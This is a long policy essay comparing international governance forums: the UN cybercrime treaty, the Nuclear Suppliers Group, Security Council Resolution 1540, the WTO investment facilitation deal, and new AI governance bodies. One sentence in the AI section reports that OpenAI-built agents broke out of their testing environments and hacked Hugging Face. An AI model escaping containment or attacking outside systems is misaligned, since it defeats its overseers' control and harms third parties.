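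The Budapest Convention would allow the same request, even for a crime with a one-year sentence, and it also permits a refusal on political grounds. But most governments from outside the Council of Europe needed every existing party's agreement to join it. Some Budapest parties are not democracies, but this screening has kept the treaty among states that roughly trust one another. Most of the extra risk in the UN treaty therefore comes from which states can use it, rather than from its terms. Wider membership is also the UN treaty's main benefit. Once Vietnam and Britain have both ratified it, for example, their police will have a common legal basis for requests.

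The UN treaty's breadth has not yet brought the essential countries together. Police most need help from the countries where criminals live and where companies store the evidence. Seger calls Russia the largest source of cybercrime, and many of the largest email and cloud companies are American. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention but has not signed the UN treaty, while Russia has signed the UN treaty and refuses to join the Budapest Convention. Seger thinks Russia is unlikely to cooperate in good faith even if it ratifies the UN treaty.

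### Reservations and a second negotiation

States can also join the UN treaty without accepting all of it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it says conflict with Islamic law and its own social values. Two of these three articles are UN additions to the Budapest list, so the first state to ratify has already opted out of much of what was new.

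All three states that have ratified also reject the clause that lets parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* suggests that this clause might allow a case against Russia over its cyber operations. Russia could prevent this by rejecting the clause too. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia plans to ratify with reservations, though nobody yet knows which ones.

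The repressive governments that lost the votes in 2024 will soon have another chance. To get the treaty adopted, negotiators left out the vague crimes that Russia wanted, such as extremism and incitement to subversion, but agreed to hold talks on a further protocol. Russia has now proposed offences involving extremism, public disorder and "historical content", according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and asked for evidence that existing treaties leave a gap. Many more countries are likely to support other proposals to tackle online scams and violence against women and children.

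Outside critics may find it harder to influence this round. Rights groups and companies had unusual access to the original negotiations, and governments added some safeguards in response. But in January 2026, states failed to agree on how much these groups may participate in the conference that will oversee the treaty. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, which reflects the views of a coalition of companies and rights groups, warns that the treaty's focus on states could set a precedent for other subjects, including AI standards.

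The protocol talks begin in January 2027. If they don't reach consensus, two thirds of the states that are parties to the convention can adopt a protocol, though no state will have to join it. A government that has signed but not ratified the convention will have no vote, so the democracies that defeated Iran's amendments will be able to vote only if they ratify in time.

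## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: export rules made by the exporters

The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group affect non-members through trade, whereas a cybercrime treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The group is a coalition of 48 governments that agree on which nuclear goods need controls and on what conditions they will sell them. It has no treaty, so a buyer can't avoid the conditions by refusing to ratify one. A country that wants a reactor from a member has to meet the conditions or look for another seller, and most of the likely sellers are members.

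The conditions go beyond those of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every state has joined. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting used by the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help each other use it.

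### Seven governments in London

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, and neither had France, a major exporter. The treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and equipment but did not cover technology, such as plant designs.

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference, probably because it would be easier to manage, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Americans met secretly in London in April 1975 with the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

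France was the hardest to persuade, partly because it feared that other countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. It joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The United States accepted these terms because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France.

By November, the seven had agreed on guidelines and a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under safeguards. Buyers also had to promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers would show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. Canada wanted buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, not only the imported items. France refused, so the seven settled for guidelines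 without that requirement.

The group had grown to fifteen by the time it published its guidelines in 1978. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British archives to show how members chose the newcomers. They considered Australia, which could supply uranium, but decided that inviting it would mean inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. They also discussed bringing in developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision.

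### How the group works now

The group still decides by consensus and has no secretariat or budget. It keeps two sets of guidelines. The first covers goods designed for nuclear use, and since 1992 it has required full-scope safeguards in any buying country that is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must meet further conditions, such as having an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The second set, also from 1992, covers "dual-use" goods such as certain pumps, valves and lasers, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The exporting government judges the risk that a buyer will misuse these goods.

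The guidelines are not legally binding. Each member writes them into its own law and decides on its own export licences. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a pump to a particular buyer, Japan is supposed to consult Germany before it licenses the same sale. Otherwise the buyer could try one country after another.

Nobody checks whether members apply the rules correctly. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) recounts that Russia sold fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007, claiming exceptions for reactor safety and for agreements that predated the 1992 rule. China used the exception for earlier agreements to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other members thought the evidence for these claims was weak, but they could only complain.

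### The developing countries' objection

About 145 UN members have no vote in the group, and many of them could not easily get one. Members weigh several factors when considering an applicant, including whether it can supply the listed goods or ships them through its territory, so a country that only buys nuclear technology is a poor candidate.

These countries argue that they are already entitled to access because they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and Article IV promised them peaceful technology in exchange. The suppliers then added conditions that the treaty does not contain. In May 2026, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), made for the movement's NPT members, called any restriction on transfers to parties with full-scope safeguards inconsistent with the "letter and spirit" of the treaty. By that standard, suppliers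 cannot legitimately require an Additional Protocol before selling enrichment technology, however useful the extra inspections may be. Pakistan raised a similar worry about AI in 2026, when it warned against gatekeeping.

The group answers in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (IAEA, 2026), which it sends to all IAEA members. The document says that every state has the right to decide what it exports and that the group never votes on a licence. Members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most members also import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as outsiders. Not all members are rich countries, and *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026) notes that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have held the chair since 2022.

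The point about sovereignty is legally strong, since Article IV does not say which country must sell what to whom. But members coordinate more closely than it suggests. They consult each other about refusals so that their separate national decisions will match.

Reitmann notes that two UN reviews in 2022 contained no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. In the same year, export controls of all kinds covered 2 percent of the European Union's exports. Governments refused 0.04 percent of all exports, or about one in fifty of the controlled ones. These figures omit sales that nobody attempted because the buyer or the exporter expected a refusal. Still, if the controls were keeping many countries from nuclear power, the reviews should have found some cases.

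The complaint about participation is harder to answer, and the group does not really try to. It says in its document that members "understand the reasons" for concern about requirements that outsiders had no part in making, and then defends its aims. The group publishes its lists and holds seminars for non-members, which gives them the usable information that Buchanan and Keohane ask for. But its meetings are confidential, and outsiders have no formal way to contest a decision.

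### An exemption for India

The rule on full-scope safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade, because India had nuclear weapons and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. In 2005, President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen that trade. The United States then asked the group to exempt India.

The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes the September 2008 meeting in Vienna where the group approved the exemption for India. Six countries, including Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, led calls for the exemption to end if India tested another weapon and to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently held out longest, but they gave way on the third day after slight changes to the text and an Indian statement repeating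 its moratorium on tests. One diplomat asked, "NPT RIP?", and another told Reuters that many had felt pressured by the Americans.

In return, India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and follow the group's guidelines. The exemption does not automatically end if India tests a weapon. Several members said they would expect it to lapse, but a single member could block a collective decision to cut off trade.

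Indonesia's position makes the charge of double standards easy to understand. Indonesia joined the NPT, renounced nuclear weapons and put its whole programme under safeguards. India, which did none of these things, can now buy reactors and fuel from the same suppliers. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said India's exemption broke the NPT's rules, which is debatable because the treaty requires safeguards on the exported material and the exemption covers only safeguarded facilities. But in 1995 the NPT's parties had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition for new supply, and the much smaller Nuclear Suppliers Group set that condition aside for India.

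Defenders of the deal replied that it brought more of India's facilities under inspection and committed India to exporting carefully. These were real gains, but India got the exemption because a great power sponsored it. The consensus rule protected France in 1975, when the other members needed it. The rule did much less for Ireland and New Zealand, which had the same formal veto but could not easily use it against the United States. Keohane's worry about weak states being afraid to defy a powerful partner evidently applies inside clubs too.

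India's view of the rules changed once they worked in its favour. Sood, in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*, writes that India considered itself a target of such controls during the Cold War, and that the exemption encouraged it to seek membership in all four export control groups. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". India still cannot join the suppliers' group because members cannot agree on admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. Pakistan is also interested in joining and faces the same obstacle, along with concern about its record of spreading nuclear technology.

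### Would a wider forum have agreed on anything?

Suppliers can also defend the group on practical grounds, arguing that a forum open to their customers would have agreed on nothing. Kissinger's advisers thought a small meeting was more likely to reach consensus.

Importing countries did get such a forum. In February 1980, a large international study of the nuclear fuel cycle concluded that supply could be made more reliable while limiting the spread of weapons, the IAEA Bulletin reported. The IAEA then set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, which aimed to decide by consensus. Its first two sessions settled matters such as how to rotate the chair and distribute documents, according to a United Nations conference paper. The third produced a list of eight "provisional, indicative" headings for discussion. The committee's talks lapsed later in the decade without an agreement on supply.

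The committee's failure fits the suppliers' argument but is a poor test of it, because the suppliers had little reason to make the talks succeed. They could already apply their own published guidelines without anyone's permission. In 1981 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the United States seemed to be considered a "lukewarm" participant. Even a much smaller committee might have failed if it had included a large exporter that preferred the existing arrangement.

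The suppliers' group deadlocked too, holding no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. This was mainly because France would not accept full-scope safeguards and President Carter's administration had turned to another forum. France also argued that more meetings would anger developing countries, which already suspected the suppliers of ganging up on them. If France was sincere, the group's lack of legitimacy among outsiders helped stop it from working.

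The group finally adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, following a recommendation from a committee of the 1990 NPT review conference, a much larger forum. By then, France had also decided to join the NPT. So a wide forum could support a demanding principle, and the main obstacle had been France, an essential exporter.

The group has been able to agree on changes to its technical lists, which it amended in 2023, 2024 and 2025. One change adjusted the temperature range for turboexpanders, a type of gas turbine. None of the NPT's preparatory meetings in those three years agreed on a substantive outcome, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It seems unlikely that those meetings could have settled technical details of this kind.

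### Did the controls slow weapons programmes?

The group's claim to output legitimacy depends on whether its controls keep countries from getting the bomb. The best evidence in Stewart's history comes from a gap in those controls. France agreed in 1977 to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, closing off one source of plutonium. But Pakistan was already pursuing enriched uranium. The engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and was buying parts from its suppliers. Many of these parts were dual-use goods that the trigger list did not cover.

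As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with high-frequency current but also have common industrial uses. When Britain decided to control inverter exports in October 1978, the group had stopped meeting, so Britain had to approach other governments separately. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Iraq later used dual-use imports in a secret weapons programme, although it was a party to the NPT. The discovery of that programme in 1991 gave the group's members the political support they needed to adopt the dual-use list.

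In 1981, Britain proposed controls on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee, a separate group of exporters that interprets the NPT's supply rules. One reason it gave was that developing countries were less likely to attack that committee as a club of nuclear haves. But the committee could cover only goods designed for nuclear use, so the resulting controls were limited.

Stewart thinks the suppliers' group would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods sooner if it had kept meeting. That seems right, and Pakistan's purchases abroad suggest that it would have progressed more slowly without them. But controls were missing or incomplete in these cases, so we cannot tell from them how long a complete set would have delayed Pakistan, or whether it would have learned to make the parts itself. An American official warned in 1976 that the guidelines could not prevent "indigenous"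 development.

Simple comparisons between countries would not settle the question either. Suppliers watch the most determined buyers most closely, which makes the controls look ineffective, while a country that never wanted a bomb can look like a success for them. The controls may also be weakening. Reitmann reports that members share less information as relations between them worsen, which makes it easier for a buyer to find a government that has not heard about earlier refusals.

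### Resolution 1540: fifteen members legislate for all

Export controls agreed by 48 governments do little to stop a smuggler who works in other countries. In early 2004, Pakistan admitted that Khan had been involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. On 28 April, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which requires every state to keep "appropriate effective" controls on exports and shipments that could help produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire these weapons.

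The resolution is not a treaty, so the Vienna Convention's rule that a treaty cannot bind outsiders did not apply. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also accept some later rules in advance, but each can vote on those rules. Most UN members have no vote in the Council, and of the fifteen that have one, five hold permanent seats and vetoes.

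Even fewer states were involved in the drafting. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States spent about three months on its proposal, three more persuading the other four permanent members, and a final month on the ten elected members. Other governments asked for an open debate, which the Council held six days before adopting the resolution. Ahlström reports in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that most speakers supported the substance, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for all states.

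In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, Nambiar (2004), India's ambassador, complained that the UN Security Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had not given it. He said India would not accept outside norms that conflicted with its interests. RFE/RL reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation. According to the Security Council record, Pakistan, then a member, supported the resolution after three revisions but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

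The resolution's defenders said that it filled an urgent gap. The NPT dealt with states and barely covered private smugglers, and Ahlström notes that amending it could have taken years of difficult negotiation. He finds nothing in the Charter that clearly forbids such a resolution, though some lawyers think the Council may act only on specific threats. IILJ's *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2006) points out that, in practice, states can ignore the Council if it stretches its powers too far. This is a serious limit on a rule that needs nearly 200 governments to pass laws and train customs officers.

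The resolution defines the goods to control partly by reference to "multilateral treaties and arrangements", and the suppliers' group is one such arrangement. It does not require anyone to follow the group's guidelines, and it states that it does not alter rights under the NPT. A small country could write its own list of sensitive valves and lasers, but copying an existing one is much easier. Reitmann says many states have done this, often by adopting the European Union's regulation, which combines the lists of all the main export control groups.

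## Investment facilitation at the World Trade Organization: a large coalition blocked by a few members

A coalition made up mostly of developing countries has written an agreement on foreign investment at the WTO, but India, which sees itself as a defender of developing countries there, has kept it out of the WTO's rules. The United States has not joined the coalition. The sides are almost the reverse of those in the dispute over nuclear export rules, where developing countries complain that rich suppliers wrote the rules without them.

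The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement began as informal talks among a group of developing and least developed countries in April 2017, according to a WTO factsheet of the same name. (The least developed countries are the poorest ones, on a list kept by the UN.) By December, 70 members were taking part, and they finished the text in November 2023. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, gives China a larger role, reporting that it first raised the issue in 2016 and has led the effort since. South Korea and Chile coordinate the group.

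Of the WTO's 166 members, 131 (79 percent) now back the agreement. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) quotes a count of 94 developing countries among them, or 72 percent of the coalition. Of these, 29 are least developed countries, more than three quarters of the 37 that belong to the WTO according to Jose's *WTO Investment Facilitation Joint Statement Initiative* (2026). A smaller share of small island states has joined, 16 of 28 by Jose's count.

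### What the parties promise

A South Korean company that wanted to build a battery factory in Zambia would need several permits, and it might struggle to find out which ministry issues each one or what the application must contain. Jose explains in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* that parties to the agreement must publish their laws and authorisation requirements for foreign investors, simplify their procedures, and cooperate with each other and with investors.

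The agreement leaves out the most disputed parts of investment law. It does not cover market access, so Zambia could still reserve battery-making for local firms. It also does not cover investment protection or investors' lawsuits against governments, so if Zambia later seized the factory, the company could not use this agreement to sue.

Developing countries can make particular duties conditional on receiving technical help, much as under the London Amendment on ozone. But the parties have not decided whether to set up a dedicated fund. At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, China offered $1.59 million for technical assistance and Britain gave £750,000 to a related World Bank fund. The European Investment Bank offered up to €300 million, but to finance investment projects in countries that had joined.

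The agreement requires little of a government that has already streamlined its procedures, but a poor country's government may have to change how several ministries and local authorities work and then keep the new system running.

The gains are uncertain. The coordinators' press release, WTO's *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement*, cites research estimating that the agreement could raise foreign direct investment worldwide by at least 9.1 percent, and world output by almost 1 percent over ten years. Jose warns against expecting too much, especially for the smallest and poorest countries. Investors care about market size, natural resources and workers' skills, and better paperwork rarely decides where they invest. A worldwide estimate also doesn't show how much of the new investment would reach Zambia rather than Indonesia.

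### Why one objection is enough

The WTO calls an agreement among only some of its members "plurilateral". Its founding treaty, signed in Marrakesh in 1994, lists these agreements in Annex 4. To add one, the parties must first ask either the Ministerial Conference, where all members' ministers meet, or the General Council, which acts for the Conference between meetings. All 166 members then consider the request, including those that don't intend to join.

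Under Article X:9, WTO members "may decide exclusively by consensus" to add the agreement. Elsewhere the treaty lets members vote if consensus fails, although they almost never do, but the word "exclusively" rules out a vote here. The 131 supporters are well above the two thirds that could adopt a text at most international conferences, but a single objection would block the agreement even if the other 165 members supported it.

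India therefore has more power here than it would have by refusing to ratify an ordinary treaty. It can stop other countries from making their agreement part of WTO law, even though the agreement would not bind India.

Some coalitions have bypassed the rule by using their schedules, the lists of commitments that each WTO member has. 55 members wrote new rules on regulating services into theirs. Those rules took effect in 2024, and other members had little chance to veto them. According to *After Yaoundé* (2026), a commentary from the German development institute IDOS, the investment agreement can't be adopted this way.

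### From three objectors to one

India had already opposed negotiating on investment facilitation at the 2022 ministerial conference in Geneva, before the text existed. The supporters first asked to add the agreement to Annex 4 at Abu Dhabi in February 2024. Engineering News' *India, South Africa block major investment deal at WTO talks* (2024) reports that India and South Africa filed a formal objection. Türkiye was also opposed. The supporters have now made twelve requests, mostly at the General Council, and all have failed.

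The opposition then shrank. South Africa announced in December 2025 that it would stop blocking the agreement. Türkiye's minister did the same in the opening session at Yaoundé and received a standing ovation. On 28 March, India was the only member to object. Kanth reports that Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, and Cameroon, the host, had pleaded with India because they hoped for more investment in Africa. Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister, wrote afterwards that his country had shown "the courage to stand alone".

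The coordinators say that 165 members supported the decision, but that figure probably overstates active support, since some members may only have kept quiet. Kanth puts the number of active supporters at around 130. The United States seems to have been one of the members that kept quiet. According to Third World Network, it had never objected to the agreement by December 2025, although China was promoting it and the United States had not joined.

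### India's legal case

India and South Africa set out their objections in *The Legal Status of 'Joint Statement Initiatives' and Their Negotiated Outcomes* (2021), arguing that the WTO exists for negotiations among all its members, on subjects they have agreed to negotiate. Namibia later joined them. India (2021) accepted that any group may meet and discuss what it likes, but said the group must follow the WTO's fundamental rules to bring the result into the organisation.

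India adds that members have already refused to negotiate on investment. In a 2025 submission quoted by Third World Network, it pointed out that in 2004 the General Council dropped the topic of trade and investment from the agenda of the Doha Round, the last attempt at a broad trade deal.

The wording of Article X:9 weakens this argument. It begins with a request from "the Members parties to a trade agreement", so its drafters evidently expected some members to conclude an agreement before the rest approved it. It does not require permission to start negotiating. It is also doubtful that the 2004 decision bars an investment facilitation agreement, since it removed investment from one round of talks and did not permanently forbid members from agreeing among themselves to publish their permit rules.

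CFR's *How India Disrupts and Navigates the WTO* offers another counterexample, the WTO's agreement on government procurement, which benefits only its signatories and which members have since revised without a similar objection. But the procurement agreement was in Annex 4 from the beginning, as part of a package that every founding member accepted. It therefore shows that the WTO can host coalition agreements, but not that a member has to allow new ones.

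On that last point India is plainly right. Article X:9 lets any member refuse without giving a good reason. The European Union did not really answer the legal objection in 2021 when it said that the benefits mattered and that legal form should be secondary (Kanth, 2021, *JSIs lack legal status, fragments WTO*).

### Who sets the agenda

India and South Africa's broader objection is that coalitions would set the WTO's agenda and leave other members with less to bargain with. For example, India might want looser rules on food subsidies while the European Union wants rules on investment. If every member must accept both as one package, India can withhold its agreement on investment until it gets something on food. If the EU can instead make investment rules with willing partners and still put them in the WTO rulebook, it no longer needs India's agreement and has less reason to discuss food.

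Small delegations, already short of staff, would also have to follow several negotiations at once. India (2021) cited the Tokyo Round codes, earlier trade agreements that bound only some countries and made it hard to tell which obligations countries had to each other. Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand legal scholar and critic of the agreement, is most worried about the precedent. In Scoop's *What WTO's Failure To Adopt The Investment Facilitation Agreement Really Means*, she predicts that once such deals become normal, "a tsunami of plurilaterals" will sink the multilateral system.

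Supporters reply that the agreement places no duties on members that stay out, and legally this is true. Outsiders also gain from it, because parties must extend their reforms to investors from all WTO members. An Indian company applying to build a factory in Zambia would get the same published rules and simpler procedures as a South Korean one.

Non-members may still feel some pressure. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, who want India to lift its veto, note in St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* that the 131 supporters receive more than 70 percent of the world's foreign direct investment. They expect the coalition's standards to become benchmarks for everyone. A country that fell short of them would look less attractive to investors, but it would not lose access to goods, as a buyer can under the nuclear suppliers' rules.

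The complaint about bargaining concerns what members will negotiate next, so the reply about duties does not answer it. The record gives that complaint some support, but not enough to make India's case. Talks on agriculture have been stuck for almost two decades, so the investment coalition cannot have caused the deadlock, though it might make it harder to end. But India has now used its veto repeatedly without getting a deal on agriculture in return, and other governments can find investment rules elsewhere, including in deals with India. Mehta (2026), in *India’s WTO Paradox*, lists India's recent trade deals with the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Britain and four other European countries, along with a concluded negotiation with the EU, and says that India values their modern chapters on investment and digital trade.

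The fear of a precedent is better founded, since other proposals are pending. A separate coalition wants to add an agreement on electronic commerce, and the United States has proposed making open plurilateral deals much easier. However, admitting the investment agreement would not remove anyone's veto over the next one. In December 2025, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Bangladesh, South Africa and Türkiye opposed adding the e-commerce agreement. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil already belonged to the investment coalition, and Bangladesh joined it three months later, so these four evidently backed one coalition agreement without accepting such agreements in general.

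### Developing countries on both sides

The African, Caribbean and Pacific group's position is similarly mixed. According to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), 40 of the group's 64 members support the investment agreement. Yet the group stated in an October 2026 paper that coalition deals must stay within the WTO's mandate and are no substitute for its normal procedures, a view close to India's.

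The blog calls this inconsistent. It may be, especially if the diplomats who wrote the paper did not consult those working on investment. But a government could reasonably want this agreement and also want protection against a later one that suits it less. Viewing the Global South's position this way is more useful than asking whether it favours coalitions.

Kelsey says powerful countries, including China, put enormous pressure on developing countries to accept the agreement. The European financing did offer some inducement, since it was for projects in countries that had joined. But pressure does not easily explain why the African Group pleaded with India to let the agreement through.

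Analysts disagree about India's motives. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) argues that India mainly wants to counter China and may be seeking leverage in other disputes. Axel Berger and Clara Brandi, writing for IDOS, think India is protecting its veto. Mehta criticises the policy but is more sympathetic about its cause. He thinks India fears binding commitments at the WTO because it has less control over the terms there than in a bilateral deal. All three explanations are consistent with India opposing procedures it has largely adopted at home, so its behaviour on this agreement cannot show which is right.

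### What the supporters can do without India

At Copenhagen, a few objections left some of the promised climate money without a clear legal basis. The investment coalition depends less on formal adoption, because its members can put the agreement into effect among themselves. On 29 March 2026, the day after India's veto, they declared that they would carry on. *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement*, from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), describes the declaration as the start of entry into force and implementation. The coordinators said only that they were determined to achieve both, preferably within the WTO.

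The e-commerce coalition went further at Yaoundé, where its 66 members adopted interim arrangements for bringing their agreement into force while they keep trying to add it to WTO law, according to SUFE's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). About 60 WTO members also run their own system for appealing trade disputes, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

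WTO members can also dispute this route, as they did in July, when the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned the e-commerce deal's status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the WTO's director-general got her "knuckles rapped". To avoid such disputes, a coalition may have to do without the WTO's name and staff.

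The investment agreement should survive such a move better than most treaties would. If Zambia publishes its permit rules, investors benefit whether or not India does the same, so India is not an essential party. There is no obvious leakage either, since a reform in Zambia does not make India's paperwork worse. Jose says a main attraction for governments is the signal that a binding, internationally recognised commitment sends to investors. A separate treaty would also bind governments, but investors may take less notice of it.

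The parties would lose the use of the WTO's committees and its dispute settlement system, and poor countries might have to send officials to yet another body. Berger and Brandi also doubt that governments will keep putting effort into WTO negotiations over the longer term if the organisation cannot incorporate the results. They note that the EU and a group of Pacific trading partners are already discussing digital trade outside it.

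### India's September proposal

On 16 September 2026, India circulated "guiding principles" for safeguards on coalition agreements. They include keeping such agreements open to all members, respecting the rule against discrimination between trading partners, and protecting non-participants and the WTO's resources. A few days earlier, a New Delhi summit of the BRICS countries, which include China and India, had recognised the importance of finding "appropriate pathways" for bringing coalition agreements into WTO law.

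Sauvant and Aggarwal had suggested something similar in June. All members would adopt a declaration alongside the investment agreement, stating that the agreement set no precedent, that any member could join later, and that it did not affect non-participants' rights. This would meet several of India's stated concerns but would not protect its bargaining power, because the coalition would still get its agreement without giving India anything on agriculture.

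Trade β Blog reports that experts disagree about whether India is softening its position or only wants to appear more conciliatory. India's proposal contains principles but no safeguards, and members may not agree on safeguards until they settle a much larger package of WTO reforms. According to WTO (2026), members discussed the proposal in October alongside proposals from China and Britain, and planned another session on reform for 9 December. All members want to keep the consensus rule, so India could help write the safeguards and still refuse the investment agreement.

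## AI in 2025 and 2026: the UN Dialogue, the coalition declarations and China's new organization

India can keep the investment agreement out of WTO law because trade already has an organisation with its own rulebook. AI has no such organisation, so any group of governments can start a forum without asking the others, and several did in 2025 and 2026. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that before then, governments, companies and international bodies had produced hundreds of guides and frameworks on AI, but only a few states took part steadily in the most important ones.

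The newer forums differ greatly in who takes part and what they do. None has produced a binding limit on frontier AI.

| Forum or text | Who takes part | Task | Output so far | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies and civil society | Discussion | An 18-page summary by the co-chairs | Ten months from launch to first session |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 independent experts | Evidence, without policy advice | A first report and a brief on AI agents | Three months for the report |
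| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | A joint appeal | Three requests | Eleven weeks after the Dialogue's first session |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Voluntary commitments | Promises on testing, shutdown and reporting | Seven weeks after the Call |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and 36 other states | Help with AI skills and technology | A founding agreement | Just under a year from proposal to signing |

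### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

In 2024, governments agreed in the UN's Global Digital Compact to hold a worldwide dialogue on AI. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part. According to IISD, it was meant to make AI governance reflect the priorities of every nation, including those without advanced technology.

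Six months of consultations before the UN Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means developing the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the Dialogue will lead to a binding limit, because governments would have to ratify it.

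The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. They argued that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Nobody else had to agree to the wording, so the two ambassadors could write the summary quickly, but it commits no government to anything. Their successors are expected to work towards common understandings at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center, a research group at New York University, thinks this will be difficult because the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it harder to agree on substance.

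The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York, which would bring the total to four days of meetings. Tanner and colleagues report that experts and officials at a private event in July disagreed about the value of the Geneva session. Some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

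The Scientific Panel has a three-year term. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel finished its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China another 15 percent.

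The co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies, because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The Panel may still make later negotiations fairer, because it gives understaffed delegations an assessment that no AI power wrote for its own purposes. In September it also published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

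### Proposals for a UN framework

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

Singapore was more tentative. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with frontier models. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps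 a new institution to set technical standards. He also said any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake.

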